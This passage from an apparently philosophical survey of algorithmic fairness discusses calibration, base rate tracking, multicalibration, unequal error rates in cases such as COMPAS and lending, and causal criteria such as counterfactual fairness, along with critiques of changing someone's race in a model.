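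The film example is convincing, but the parole example has a gap. Equal error rates make the harm equal only among prisoners who would not reoffend. Suppose the judge refuses parole to 30% of these prisoners in each sex, and that half of all the men and 30% of all the women would reoffend. The judge then wrongly refuses parole to 15% of all the men and 21% of all the women. The example also concerns a yes-or-no label, which the judge gets by applying different thresholds to calibrated scores, so it doesn't show that miscalibrated scores can be fair.

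In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) compares risk scores with hiring. He imagines a job market in which past sexism has left more men than women qualified for certain jobs. Suppose that half the male applicants and a fifth of the female applicants are qualified, and that an interview passes 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people of either sex. Among those who pass, 80% of the men are qualified but only 50% of the women. An employer who wanted a pass to indicate the same chance of being qualified for both sexes would have to mark women more harshly than men.

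Few people would say that fairness requires this. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore finds three claims that can't all be true: that miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, that it is unfair in sentencing, and that the two cases don't differ in this respect. He is confident that people should judge both cases alike. He is less sure what that judgment should be, but he leans towards denying that calibration is necessary for fairness.

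A defender of calibration could say that an interview mark differs from a risk score. The mark records how well someone performed, and the women who passed did perform well. The score is supposed to be a probability, and if it is wrong for one group, anyone who relies on it will have false beliefs about that group. But an employer who reads a pass as an 80% chance of being qualified makes the same mistake, so the difference lies in how people use the mark or score.

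### Tracking base rates

Eva's alternative to calibration, base rate tracking, compares only averages. It requires the gap between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. The idea is that an algorithm may treat two groups differently only to the extent that they differ. Half of the criterion requires groups with similar base rates to get similar average scores. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024), Eva presents this half as a group version of Dwork and colleagues' condition, one that can be checked without a similarity metric. The other half requires groups with different base rates to get different average scores. If women reoffended much less than men, a court tool that gave both sexes about the same average score would be unfair to women.

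Eva's case against calibration uses an example with four equally large groups of drivers: young with good credit, young with bad credit, old with good credit, and old with bad credit. An insurer bases its risk scores only on credit history, assigning a 5% risk of an accident to drivers with good credit and 10% to those with bad credit. The true risk for young drivers is 3.75% whatever their credit. For old drivers, it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit. Each score therefore corresponds to different true risks for young and old drivers, so calibration within age groups fails. But both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and a base rate of 3.75%, so base rate tracking holds. Eva thinks the algorithm treats neither age group unfairly, because the errors offset each other.

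In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) doubts that an old driver with good credit would find this reassuring. The score overstates her risk more than that of a young driver with good credit, and it doesn't help her that old drivers with bad credit do better than young ones with bad credit. Hu also thinks it unfair to sort young drivers by a feature that has nothing to do with their accidents.

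The criterion compares only averages, so it doesn't ensure that scores carry information about individuals. The bank in the loan example could shuffle its scores at random within each group, and the criterion would still hold because the average scores would still equal the base rates of 0.5 and 0.3.

It is also unclear why the criterion should compare differences rather than ratios. Suppose that everyone in a group with a base rate of 2/3 scores 5/6, and everyone in a group with a base rate of 1/3 scores 1/2. The scores overstate both base rates by 1/6, which is a quarter of the first group's base rate and half of the second's. Eva leaves the choice open. Stewart prefers differences, because a score that met the difference version for every possible grouping of people would have to be perfect, while one that met the ratio version could give everyone a 0.

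Stewart and colleagues proved that calibration within groups implies both versions. The coin predictor therefore satisfies both, with an average score of 0.5 in each room, so Hedden's example doesn't count against either.

### Which group gives a score its meaning?

Hu mainly argues against the idea that calibration within groups makes scores mean the same thing for everyone. She objects that each person belongs to many groups. In her example, a tool gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk, to equal numbers of people in eight categories. The table shows how many of them have the predicted outcome.

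| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, since 80% of the Black people and 80% of the white people have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age, and by race and age together. But it isn't calibrated by sex, because 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women have the outcome.

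Emily is white, female and 20. Her risk is 80% if estimated from her race or her age alone, 67.5% from her sex alone, and 70% from all three. Philosophers call the question of which figure to use the reference class problem. According to Hu, anyone who infers from calibration by race that Emily's score means the same as a Black man's assumes, without argument, that race is the right class for both of them. Race would be the right class for everyone only if no other fact about a person could change the estimate of their risk once their score and race were known.

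A method for finding the right class would not help either. Anyone who had one could look up how often people in Emily's class have the outcome, and would not need to know what her score meant.

Calibration by race establishes only that if a judge knows Emily's score and nothing else about her, learning her race gives no reason to change the estimate of her risk. But race can become relevant once the judge learns something else, such as her sex. In Hu's table, among women who score 8, the risk is 70% for Black women and 65% for white women.

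Hu considers two ways of weakening the claim. The first is that calibration makes scores mean the same thing for groups, on average, which she finds true but "cold comfort" to the individuals a tool scores. The second is Hedden's idea that miscalibration treats people unfairly because of their group membership. Hu replies that an algorithm usually combines many features and doesn't first classify someone as a woman or as white, so a statistic about women can't show that a particular woman's score is wrong because she is a woman. She allows that scores are sometimes wrong for this reason, for instance when a model fits a small minority badly, but says that the statistic alone doesn't establish it. The same problem arises when people use base rate tracking or any other group statistic to show how an algorithm treats an individual.

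She doesn't conclude that calibration is worthless. It could still have some other connection to fairness, or help investigators find a different kind of unfairness.

### Calibration in many groups at once

Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, which limits the obvious response of requiring calibration in more groups. In the loan example, the people who scored 0.6 and would have repaid form a group in which nobody defaults, so 0.6 is too high for them. Tolerating small errors hardly helps, because Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, proved that a score is calibrated to within ε for every possible grouping only if each person's score is within ε of their actual outcome, 0 or 1.

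Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed multicalibration in 2018. It covers only groups that a computer can pick out from recorded features, because no one can identify a group such as "people who will repay" in advance. These groups might include every group that a short rule can define, such as "women under 30 with no debts", and they may overlap. Within each group, among people with the same score, the share who have the outcome must be close to that score. Exceptions are allowed for at most a small part of the group.

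The algorithm starts with any scores, such as 0.5 for everyone. It searches for a group in the collection whose members with a given score have the outcome noticeably more or less often than the score indicates. It then shifts those members' scores by the size of the gap and repeats the search until it finds no gap above the tolerance.

One correction can undo another, but the process always ends. Correcting a gap of g for a share w of the population lowers the average squared error of the scores by wg². That error starts at 0.25 and can't fall below 0, so if the algorithm corrects only gaps of at least 5 points that affect at least 1% of people, it makes at most 10,000 corrections, apart from the effects of rounding. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

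In Hu's example, suppose that the collection contains groups by race, age and sex, and the tolerance is 3 points. The algorithm lowers the women's scores from 0.8 to 0.675 and raises the men's to 0.925. It then stops, because the remaining gaps by race and age are 2.5 points. Emily's new score is much closer to the 70% risk of women of her race and age. But white women of 35, whose risk is 60%, and Black women of 35, whose risk is 80%, still both receive a score of 0.675. Adding all eight categories to the collection would correct this, but people with different risks could still receive the same score if disability or neighbourhood also affected risk.

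Multicalibration can also expose the redlining bank. If the records distinguish low-risk from high-risk applicants in the north, and the collection of groups includes the low-risk ones, the algorithm will detect that these applicants have a score of 0.4 but default only 20% of the time. A bank that never collected such records would pass the test.

In 2018, Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu proposed subgroup fairness, a similar extension of statistical parity and equal false positive rates. They were worried about "fairness gerrymandering". For example, if a lender approves every Black man and white woman but refuses every Black woman and white man, and the four groups are equally large, approval rates are 50% for each race and each sex.

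Their algorithm adjusts penalties and retrains in rounds, as Agarwal and colleagues' does, but in each round it also searches a large collection of subgroups for the worst violation. This search is computationally hard in the worst case, so in practice the algorithm uses methods that aren't guaranteed to find that violation.

The protection is weaker for small subgroups. The gap between a subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate is multiplied by the share of the population that is in the subgroup and lacks the outcome, and the product must stay below a limit. A limit of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points when that share is 10%, and a gap of any size when it is 1%.

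Hu accepts that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, but denies that it makes scores mean the same thing, since an imperfect predictor must still be miscalibrated for some groups. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) partly agree, holding that statistical tools can't determine one person's probability but can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes predictions about many people at once. For example, when two models give many people very different risks, the actual rate of the outcome among those people will show that at least one model is wrong, and the modeller can correct it.

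This is a good answer for a bank that wants to know whether its scores are reliable overall, but it helps Emily less, because she wants to know whether her own score is right.

Someone also has to choose which groups to include. A natural proposal is to include only socially important groups, such as those protected by discrimination law. Stewart objects that standard non-discrimination clauses often leave out the distinction between rural and urban people, yet a significant bias against rural people would still be an ethical problem.

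## Do unequal error rates wrong anyone?

In the loan example, the bank refuses 60% of the people in group A who would have repaid and about 14% of those in group B. A reliable woman in group A who was refused can point out that an equally reliable woman in group B would probably have got the loan. ProPublica made essentially this complaint about COMPAS. If the complaint is justified, the bank owes its applicants equal error rates, even if that means more mistakes overall.

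The bank can reply that it treated her like everyone else with her score. It refuses every reliable applicant who scores 0.6 and accepts every one who scores 0.2, whatever their group. The overall rates differ only because high scores are more common among reliable applicants in group A.

### Weighing the costs of mistakes

Long defends replies of this kind. In one of his examples, a class has two sections, and the false positive rate in grading is 10% in one and 40% in the other. This gap can arise even if the teacher applies the same standard to both. Suppose the teacher fails half of the essays that only just deserve to pass, but never fails a clearly good one. If a fifth of the deserving essays are borderline in the first section and four fifths are in the second, the teacher wrongly fails 10% of the deserving essays in the first and 40% in the second. A student with a borderline essay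 had a 50% chance of failing in either section, so she has no reason to wish she had been in the other one.

Long argues that fairness requires a decision-maker to weigh the costs of mistakes equally for each group. The choice of threshold reflects how those costs are weighed. By refusing everyone whose risk of default is above 0.3, the bank treats a default as 7/3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If it kept 0.3 for group A but used 0.5 for group B, it would treat the two mistakes as equally bad in group B, and so give wrongful refusals more weight there than in group A. That would be unfair to group A even if the two groups' error rates were equal.

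Weighing costs equally can mean using different thresholds for different groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that setting bail too high may hurt members of a disadvantaged group more than others, and that Long would respond to such differences with different thresholds. Suppose a regulator puts the cost of a wrongful refusal at $300 in group B but $600 in group A, whose members have no other lender. If a default still costs $700, the threshold for group A should rise from 30% to 46%. A member of group A with a 40% risk would then get a loan, but the woman who scored 0.6 would still be refused.

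Long's argument requires the scores to be accurate for both groups. It also requires fairness to depend on how the bank decides, not on whom its mistakes affect. The woman in group A can reject the second assumption. She may say that reliable people have equal claims to a loan and should therefore face an equal risk of refusal, whatever the bank knows about them. The bank can't identify reliable people in advance, but it could equalize their risk with a lottery like the one described earlier. The problem for her view is that this would make other people worse off.

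### People far from the threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, raise the problem of infra-marginality, a statistical objection that economists already knew from tests for discrimination by human decision-makers. Whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. An error rate also counts people far from the margin, whom the lender would refuse or accept under almost any standard. The rate can therefore differ between groups, or change over time, even if the standard is the same.

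In one of Corbett-Davies and Goel's examples, prosecutors start to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people, and the courts release the new defendants before trial because they pose little risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 Black defendants would not reoffend and the courts detain 300 of them. The new policy adds 500 Black defendants who would not reoffend either, and all 500 are released. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls from 30% to 20%, so by that measure their treatment has improved, even though the policy harms Black people.

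In the expanded 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues add a medical example in which decision-makers and the people they judge want the same thing. They use survey data on about 15,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have the disease. If doctors follow a proposal to screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they test 79% of the Asian Americans who don't have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who don't.

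Doctors could screen the same share of each group (75%) by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. An Asian American patient with a 2% risk would then miss a worthwhile test, and a white patient with a 1.2% risk would have a test that wasn't worth the trouble. Equalizing the false positive rates would have much the same effect, because most people in both groups are healthy. Some patients in each group would be worse off, with no benefit to anyone that makes up for it.

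The diabetes example illustrates a general result. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, the policy that is best for each patient violates both statistical parity and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" means, roughly, that an exact match would be a coincidence with probability zero. The theorem doesn't determine how large the gap between groups will be.

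### When equal rates do harm

In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a court that detains anyone with at least a 25% risk of committing a violent crime, so it is willing to detain four people to prevent one such crime. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates is to use thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but only this order fits its argument.) In effect, the court would be willing to detain about six white defendants to prevent one violent crime, but only about three Black defendants. Long objects to this unequal weighing.

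White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% would clearly lose from the change. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that Black communities would lose too, because most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the additional people released would mostly hurt their own neighbours. This assumes that 25% is the right threshold for those communities. A community that has had many members jailed might prefer 31%, since the people released gain a great deal. But then the harm detention does would justify the higher threshold, and the threshold that equalizes error rates would be right only by coincidence.

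A court could also equalize the rates by making worse predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel kept the threshold at 25% and merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups, giving everyone in a group its average score. At first, a randomly chosen Black reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen Black non-reoffender 76% of the time. When the false positive rates matched, this figure had fallen to 57%, barely better than a coin toss. The court would then be choosing which Black defendants to detain largely by chance instead of detaining the most dangerous.

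The experiment also weakens Hardt and colleagues' hope that equal error rates would encourage decision-makers to collect better data on the group with more false positives, because the original predictions were already about as good for Black defendants as for white defendants (the corresponding figure for white defendants was 75%).

These arguments show that unequal error rates don't prove that a decision-maker used a double standard, and that some ways of removing them are harmful. But Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate risk from whatever features the designer has, and they say the available data usually limit those features. A person's estimated risk would often be different if someone had recorded different facts about her, and several philosophers think this is the source of the unfairness.

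### Showing that one is reliable

The philosopher David Gray Grant argued in 2023 that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. Living in a poor neighbourhood, for example, predicts both reoffending and failure to repay loans. A poor person who would repay therefore has trouble showing that she differs from her neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness".

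The bank offered the difference in reliable people's scores as an innocent explanation of its error rates. On Grant's argument, that difference is what the woman in group A can complain about. She is as reliable as most of the people who got loans, but she has had less chance to build up evidence of it.

The premises of this argument are that people should have a fair chance to show their merit and that disadvantage, not choice, explains why some of them can't. A critic could accept both and still doubt that the bank is the one treating the applicant unfairly, since it didn't create the disadvantage. A critic could also ask why the group matters, since the 100 reliable people in group B with high scores have the same trouble showing that they would repay. A defender can answer that bad luck affects people in every group, but that when poverty or segregation causes the trouble, a refusal adds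 to an earlier injustice.

Even if Grant is right about the complaint, equal error rates don't necessarily answer it. The correction described earlier approves some of group A's high scorers at random, including 73 reliable people and 109 who go on to default. This doesn't help any of the 73 show that they are reliable. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) calls this kind of randomization "an intuitively disturbing procedure". A bank that looked for better evidence, such as a record of paying rent on time, would come closer to giving the woman what she asks for.

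Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, also writing in 2023, ask for something like this. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. The complaint is strongest when past injustice explains the difference in accuracy, because using the model then reinforces that injustice. They insist that such reasons depend on a group's actual history. They can therefore accept that Hedden's coin predictor is fair, because the people in his two rooms have no such history, and still object to a credit score with the same statistics.

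Lazar and Stone's principle doesn't require making predictions worse for anyone just to close a gap, but it leaves open which measure of accuracy matters. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS classified 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants correctly, a much smaller gap than in false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel's model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. So someone can accept the principle and still deny that a large gap in false positive rates violates it. The principle also relies on a judgment about which compromises are unreasonable, and that will depend on what better data would cost and who would pay for it.

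### Equal care

Another defence begins with the balance between the two kinds of mistake. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman imagines a parole tool that judges 100 people in each of two groups. It wrongly rates 20 people as high risk and 6 as low risk in the first group, and 5 as high risk and 22 as low risk in the second. A high-risk rating is right about 75% of the time in both groups. But the tool's makers seem to have been anxious to avoid releasing dangerous people from the first group and detaining harmless people from the second.

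Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which further facts could overturn. Their moral premise is hard to dispute. A court would be unfair if it minded jailing innocent people less when they were Black, even if all its predictions were accurate.

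The link between care and the ratio is weaker. The bank in the loan example wrongly refuses six people for every bad loan in group A, but only two for every three bad loans in group B. Yet it uses the same threshold for both groups, so it weighs the two kinds of mistake the same way in each. We can tell whether unequal care explains a difference in ratios only if we know what ratios equal care would have produced, which depends on how risk is distributed in each group.

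A uniform threshold doesn't prove equal care either. A bank can show less concern for group A earlier, when it decides whose records to collect and check. If it has spent years learning to recognise reliable borrowers in group B and has never tried to do so in group A, applying one threshold to the resulting scores doesn't make up for the neglect.

Hellman agrees that different ratios aren't unfair in themselves, because they also depend on base rates. But she thinks they are a reason to suspect unfairness, since biased data may have caused them or the algorithm may be compounding an earlier injustice. Her preferred remedy is greater accuracy. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people, and an algorithm with access to race could take this into account. Perfect predictions would end the disparity, but partial improvements might not.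 If the bank learned to predict group B perfectly and group A no better than before, the gap in false positive rates would grow from about 46 points to 60.

### What happens to the people flagged

Whether a false positive harms anyone depends on how the decision-maker uses the prediction. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson made this point in 2019, and Grant makes it too. If a court uses COMPAS to decide whom to detain, a false positive may put a harmless person in jail, and Black defendants have reason to object that this happens to them more often. If the court instead uses the same scores to offer drug treatment or help with housing, a false positive gives someone help she needed less than the court thought.

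When a high score brings help, the error to worry about may be the false negative. In Broward County, white reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to receive a low COMPAS score. Under a programme that offered help to everyone with a high score, white defendants who needed help would miss out more often. They would then be the group with the complaint, even though the scores and error rates would be exactly the same.

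Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* retells a case of this kind from Clinton Castro (2022). A court has a limited number of vouchers for anger management counselling and gives them to defendants at high risk of violence. More men than women are at high risk, so harmless men receive vouchers more often than harmless women. Nobody seems to have a serious complaint about this. If the court lowered the bar for women until the false positive rates matched, it would send some women to counselling only because men are more violent.

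It isn't always this clear whom the errors harm. If a voucher goes to someone who doesn't need it, someone else can't have it. An offer of help may also come with supervision or penalties for missed appointments, which again gives people the court flags by mistake a reason to object.

### From error rates to an audit

Fleisher distinguishes several ways of using a criterion such as equal error rates, and rejects two of them. An auditor who calls a system unfair whenever its error rates differ treats equality as necessary for fairness, but the counselling voucher case shows that fair decisions can have unequal error rates. A developer who builds equality into training and declares the result fair treats it as sufficient. As a counterexample, Fleisher imagines a college that assesses white applicants carefully and picks Black applicants at random. The error rates could come out equal by luck,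 but the college would still be treating its Black applicants unfairly.

He proposes that satisfying or violating a criterion is only evidence of whether a system is fair. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's weapon can be stolen. The strength of the evidence from a gap in error rates also depends on what else we know, especially how likely the gap would be if the system were fair. Suppose consumers use a credit score to judge whether they can afford a loan, and everyone knows that the base rates differ. A fair score for this purpose would be calibrated and would therefore have unequal error rates, so we would learn nothing new by finding them.

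Fleisher thinks the evidence against COMPAS is much stronger, because unnecessary detention is so serious and because a fair justice system would produce roughly equal false positive rates. He reasons in part that the difference in rearrest rates is itself a product of injustice. Defenders of calibration often agree, but say the injustice is in society and not in the score. Fleisher replies that whether a system is unfair always depends on the society in which people use it. He may be right, but an official deciding whether to replace COMPAS still needs to distinguish an unfair score from an unfair society, because another score trained on the same arrests would probably show a similar gap in false positive rates.

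An auditor who finds unequal error rates should therefore look for their cause. The auditor can check whether applying a single threshold to calibrated scores would produce the whole gap. If it wouldn't, the decision-maker may be using a double standard, which it can stop doing. If it would, the auditor can ask whether the decision-maker has overlooked records that would identify more of the reliable people in group A, and whether the recorded outcomes are skewed. Those problems call for better data or a different target. Sometimes the scores are as good as anyone can make them and the groups really differ in risk. In that case, the useful changes are to what happens to people after the algorithm flags them, or to the conditions that put them at risk.

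The same caution applies to audits that compare how often each group is selected. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices and misses others that deserve scrutiny.

Evidence of unfairness is also a poor target, because changing the evidence directly alters what an auditor will find without correcting what was wrong. Fleisher calls this "news management". In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. If it had passed, the maker of a tool like COMPAS could have come close to complying by raising the scores of white defendants, which would not have freed any Black defendants.

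## Can causal criteria separate cases that statistics cannot?

An auditor cannot determine why error rates differ between groups by looking at the error rates alone. Hardt and colleagues proved this by describing two situations in which groups, scores and outcomes have exactly the same statistics, but the scores come from very different sources.

### Two lenders with the same statistics

Their example works for loans. Let G be 1 for members of group A and −1 for those of B, and suppose 88% of group A and 12% of group B would default.

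One lender scores people partly by group. Its score is X + G, where X measures an applicant's payment record (higher is worse) and G is 1 for group A and −1 for group B. X is related to default in the same way in both groups. No score is more accurate, because group membership predicts default even among people with the same record. If two applicants both have an X of 0.2, the one in group A scores 1.2 and the one in group B scores −0.8, which correspond to default risks of 92% and 17%.

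The other lender scores applicants by how poor they are. Its applicants in group A are poorer on average, and default depends only on poverty, so this is the most accurate score possible. Two equally poor applicants always get the same score.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that the two lenders' figures are identical. Any test that uses only groups, scores and outcomes must therefore pass both lenders or fail both. Both scores are calibrated within groups, and both violate equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender that uses group would have to stop and rely on X alone, but the lender that uses poverty would have to start using group, by subtracting G from its measure, so that equally poor people got different scores.

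An auditor has to know what the columns in the data describe and what causes what, because the same numbers fit both situations. This would be true even if the data included every feature.

### Changing someone's group in a model

Causal diagrams, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop, represent this knowledge. An arrow from poverty to default means that changing how poor someone is would change their risk of default. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors that nothing else in the diagram affects. To find what would happen if a variable had a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

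A common example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A causal diagram of this case has an arrow from sex to choice of department and another from department to admission. On the usual causal view, Berkeley discriminated if and only if the diagram also needs an arrow directly from sex to admission.

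Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used such models to define a fairness criterion. A decision D is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x in group g, and for every other group g′,

P(D with G set to g = d | X = x, G = g) = P(D with G set to g′ = d | X = x, G = g).

To check this, the auditor infers a person's background factors from what is known about her, changes her group in the model, and recalculates her features and the decision. This is a stronger test than editing the group on her application form, because the features that her group affects change too.

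In one of the paper's examples, a car insurer notices that people with red cars have more accidents. Aggressive drivers like red cars, but so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. To illustrate with invented numbers, let U be how aggressively someone drives and X how flashy their car is, and let G now be 1 for the group that likes red cars (group A) and 0 for group B. Suppose that X = U + 2G and that a driver's accidents cost an average of 100U dollars a year. Suppose also that the two groups are equally large, and that U has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 in each.

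If the insurer ignores race, its best linear prediction of a driver's cost is 100 + 50X dollars. A driver in group A with average aggression (U = 3) drives a car rated 5, so the insurer predicts $350. Setting her group to B in the model leaves her aggression at 3 but lowers her car's rating to 3, so the prediction falls to $250. The insurer's formula is therefore counterfactually unfair, even though it doesn't use race. If the insurer does use race, its best formula is 100X − 200G, which gives $300 whichever group she is in because the 200G term cancels the effect of her group on her choice of car.

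Counterfactual fairness is much more demanding when group membership affects the target. If discrimination by employers leaves group A poorer and poverty leads to default, group membership is a cause of default, and even a bank that predicts every default correctly violates the criterion. Kusner and colleagues accept this and would have the bank predict only the part of default that group membership doesn't cause. This also avoids the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, because the groups have equal base rates for the new target. However, the bank will still bear the losses from the defaults that its predictions leave out.

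"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its method on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from test scores and earlier grades. Its causal model assumes that an unmeasured quantity, "knowledge", affects all the grades and scores, and that race and sex affect them separately. Predictions from estimated knowledge were modestly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The causal model also assumes that knowledge is distributed identically in every race. If worse schools left students of one race knowing less law-relevant material, the method would treat that gap as bias in the tests.

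### Allowing some causal paths

Counterfactual fairness doesn't separate the two lenders either, because both violate it. Changing an applicant's group changes her score from the lender that uses group. It also changes how poor she is, which changes her score from the other lender.

Path-specific criteria can separate these cases because they allow group membership to affect a decision along some causal paths and forbid it along others. Someone who permits the path through poverty and forbids direct use of group will accept the lender that scores by poverty and reject the one that scores by group. Kusner and colleagues treat the Berkeley case this way. They think that if women chose their departments freely, the effect of sex through that choice is acceptable and only a direct effect would be unfair.

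In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues give a more complicated example. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect how well prepared they are for college. Preparation raises their test scores, but opportunities such as test coaching also raise scores directly. A college might accept the effect of race through preparation but object to its effect through coaching. To check for the effect through coaching, an auditor recalculates each applicant's test score using her actual preparation and the opportunities she would have had in another racial group.

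A causal diagram with a list of permitted paths can separate the two lenders, which the statistics could not do. But whoever is judging chooses which paths to permit. A critic who thinks that group A's poverty is the product of discrimination will forbid the path through poverty, and the diagram will then no longer separate the lenders.

### Problems with the models

Nobody can fully test a model of this kind, because its assumptions, according to Kusner and colleagues, are in general unfalsifiable even with experimental data on every variable. Suppose half of each group passes a bank's screening. In one model, each person would have had the same result as a member of the other group, while in another, each person would have had the opposite result. Both models predict a 50% pass rate in each group, even if an experimenter could assign people to groups at random. But the screening is counterfactually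 fair in the first model and as unfair as possible in the second.

This example also bears on a dispute about whether the criterion adds anything to statistical parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. In experiments, two simple methods that preserved the order of people within each group were fairer, more accurate and more efficient than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), one of the criterion's inventors, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He argues that for any predictor that satisfies parity, an adversary can choose a causal model that fits the data but makes the predictor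 counterfactually unfair, as with the bank's screening.

Silva is right that the two criteria are different, but Rosenblatt has a practical point. The original paper proved that counterfactual fairness implies parity when the background factors can be worked out exactly from the data. The fair insurer's predictions, for example, depend only on aggression, which is the same on average in both groups, so average premiums are equal too. So where base rates differ, a bank that adopts counterfactual fairness may face much the same costs as one that adopts parity.

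Nilforoshan and colleagues found a more surprising drawback when they simulated 100,000 college applicants whose race and test score the college could see. The best counterfactually fair admissions policy was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance.

Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has an 80% chance. Counterfactual fairness requires her chance to equal the chance she would have had in the other group, averaged over all the test scores she might have had there. No one's chance is above 80%, so the average can be 80% only if every one of those chances is 80%. If she might have had any score at all, everyone in the other group must have an 80% chance. The same argument, starting from an applicant in that group, shows that everyone in her own group must have an 80% chance too. Adding a feature that race doesn't affect, such as age, would let the college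 admit students by age, but still not by test score.

This result didn't apply to the insurer because group membership changed everyone's car by exactly two points. If race lowered every test score by the same amount, the college could likewise use two thresholds that differed by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare, which seems right for something as varied as schooling.

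They also proved that, for almost every distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies counterfactual fairness, a path-specific criterion or a causal version of equalized odds, there is another feasible policy that every decision-maker of a certain kind would prefer. These decision-makers may disagree about how much diversity matters, but they rank applicants of the same race in the same order. In the simulation, other policies produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. The theorem doesn't cover the preferences of applicants, some of whom would lose their places, or of people who object to the influence of race whatever the results. But someone who objects to that influence on behalf of disadvantaged applicants should be troubled by a criterion that leads a college to admit fewer of them.

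### Can anyone change only race?

Counterfactual fairness and path-specific criteria require the auditor to change a person's race or sex in a model while leaving other things as they are. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that this rests on a mistake about what race is. Most social scientists hold that races are not biological kinds. Slavery, immigration law, and segregated housing and schooling turned certain physical features into marks of status, and institutions keep them that way. If these social facts are part of what it is to be Black in America, no one can hold them fixed and change only race. Removing them leaves only skin colour or some other sign of the category.

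Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the objection at causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that any one mechanism can be changed without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to being Catholic. One could draw arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass and to belief in the Pope's infallibility, but these are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it. An individual Catholic can stop going to Mass. But if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, we could not assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same effects.

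In the Berkeley diagram, sex causes the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of men with mathematics is part of what sex means socially, so asking how Berkeley would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men do is asking about a different category. They compare an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes with one who dislikes women. The first is irrational and perhaps unkind, but we wouldn't put her in the same moral class as the second, because sex, unlike earlobe shape, affects people's prospects throughout society. The "direct effect" therefore counts as discrimination only because of the "indirect effects" that a causal analysis sets aside.

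The earlobe example is persuasive about why discrimination is wrong, but less so about how to detect it. Someone who agrees that sexism matters because of its wider setting can still find out whether a particular officer is sexist by sending her matched applications.

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments provide evidence, but she thinks they do so because we already believe that people with the same credentials should get the same treatment, whatever their race. She considers discrimination a "thick" concept like cowardice, one we use to describe and condemn at once, so no measurement free of moral assumptions could establish that it occurred.

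### Changing the signals of race

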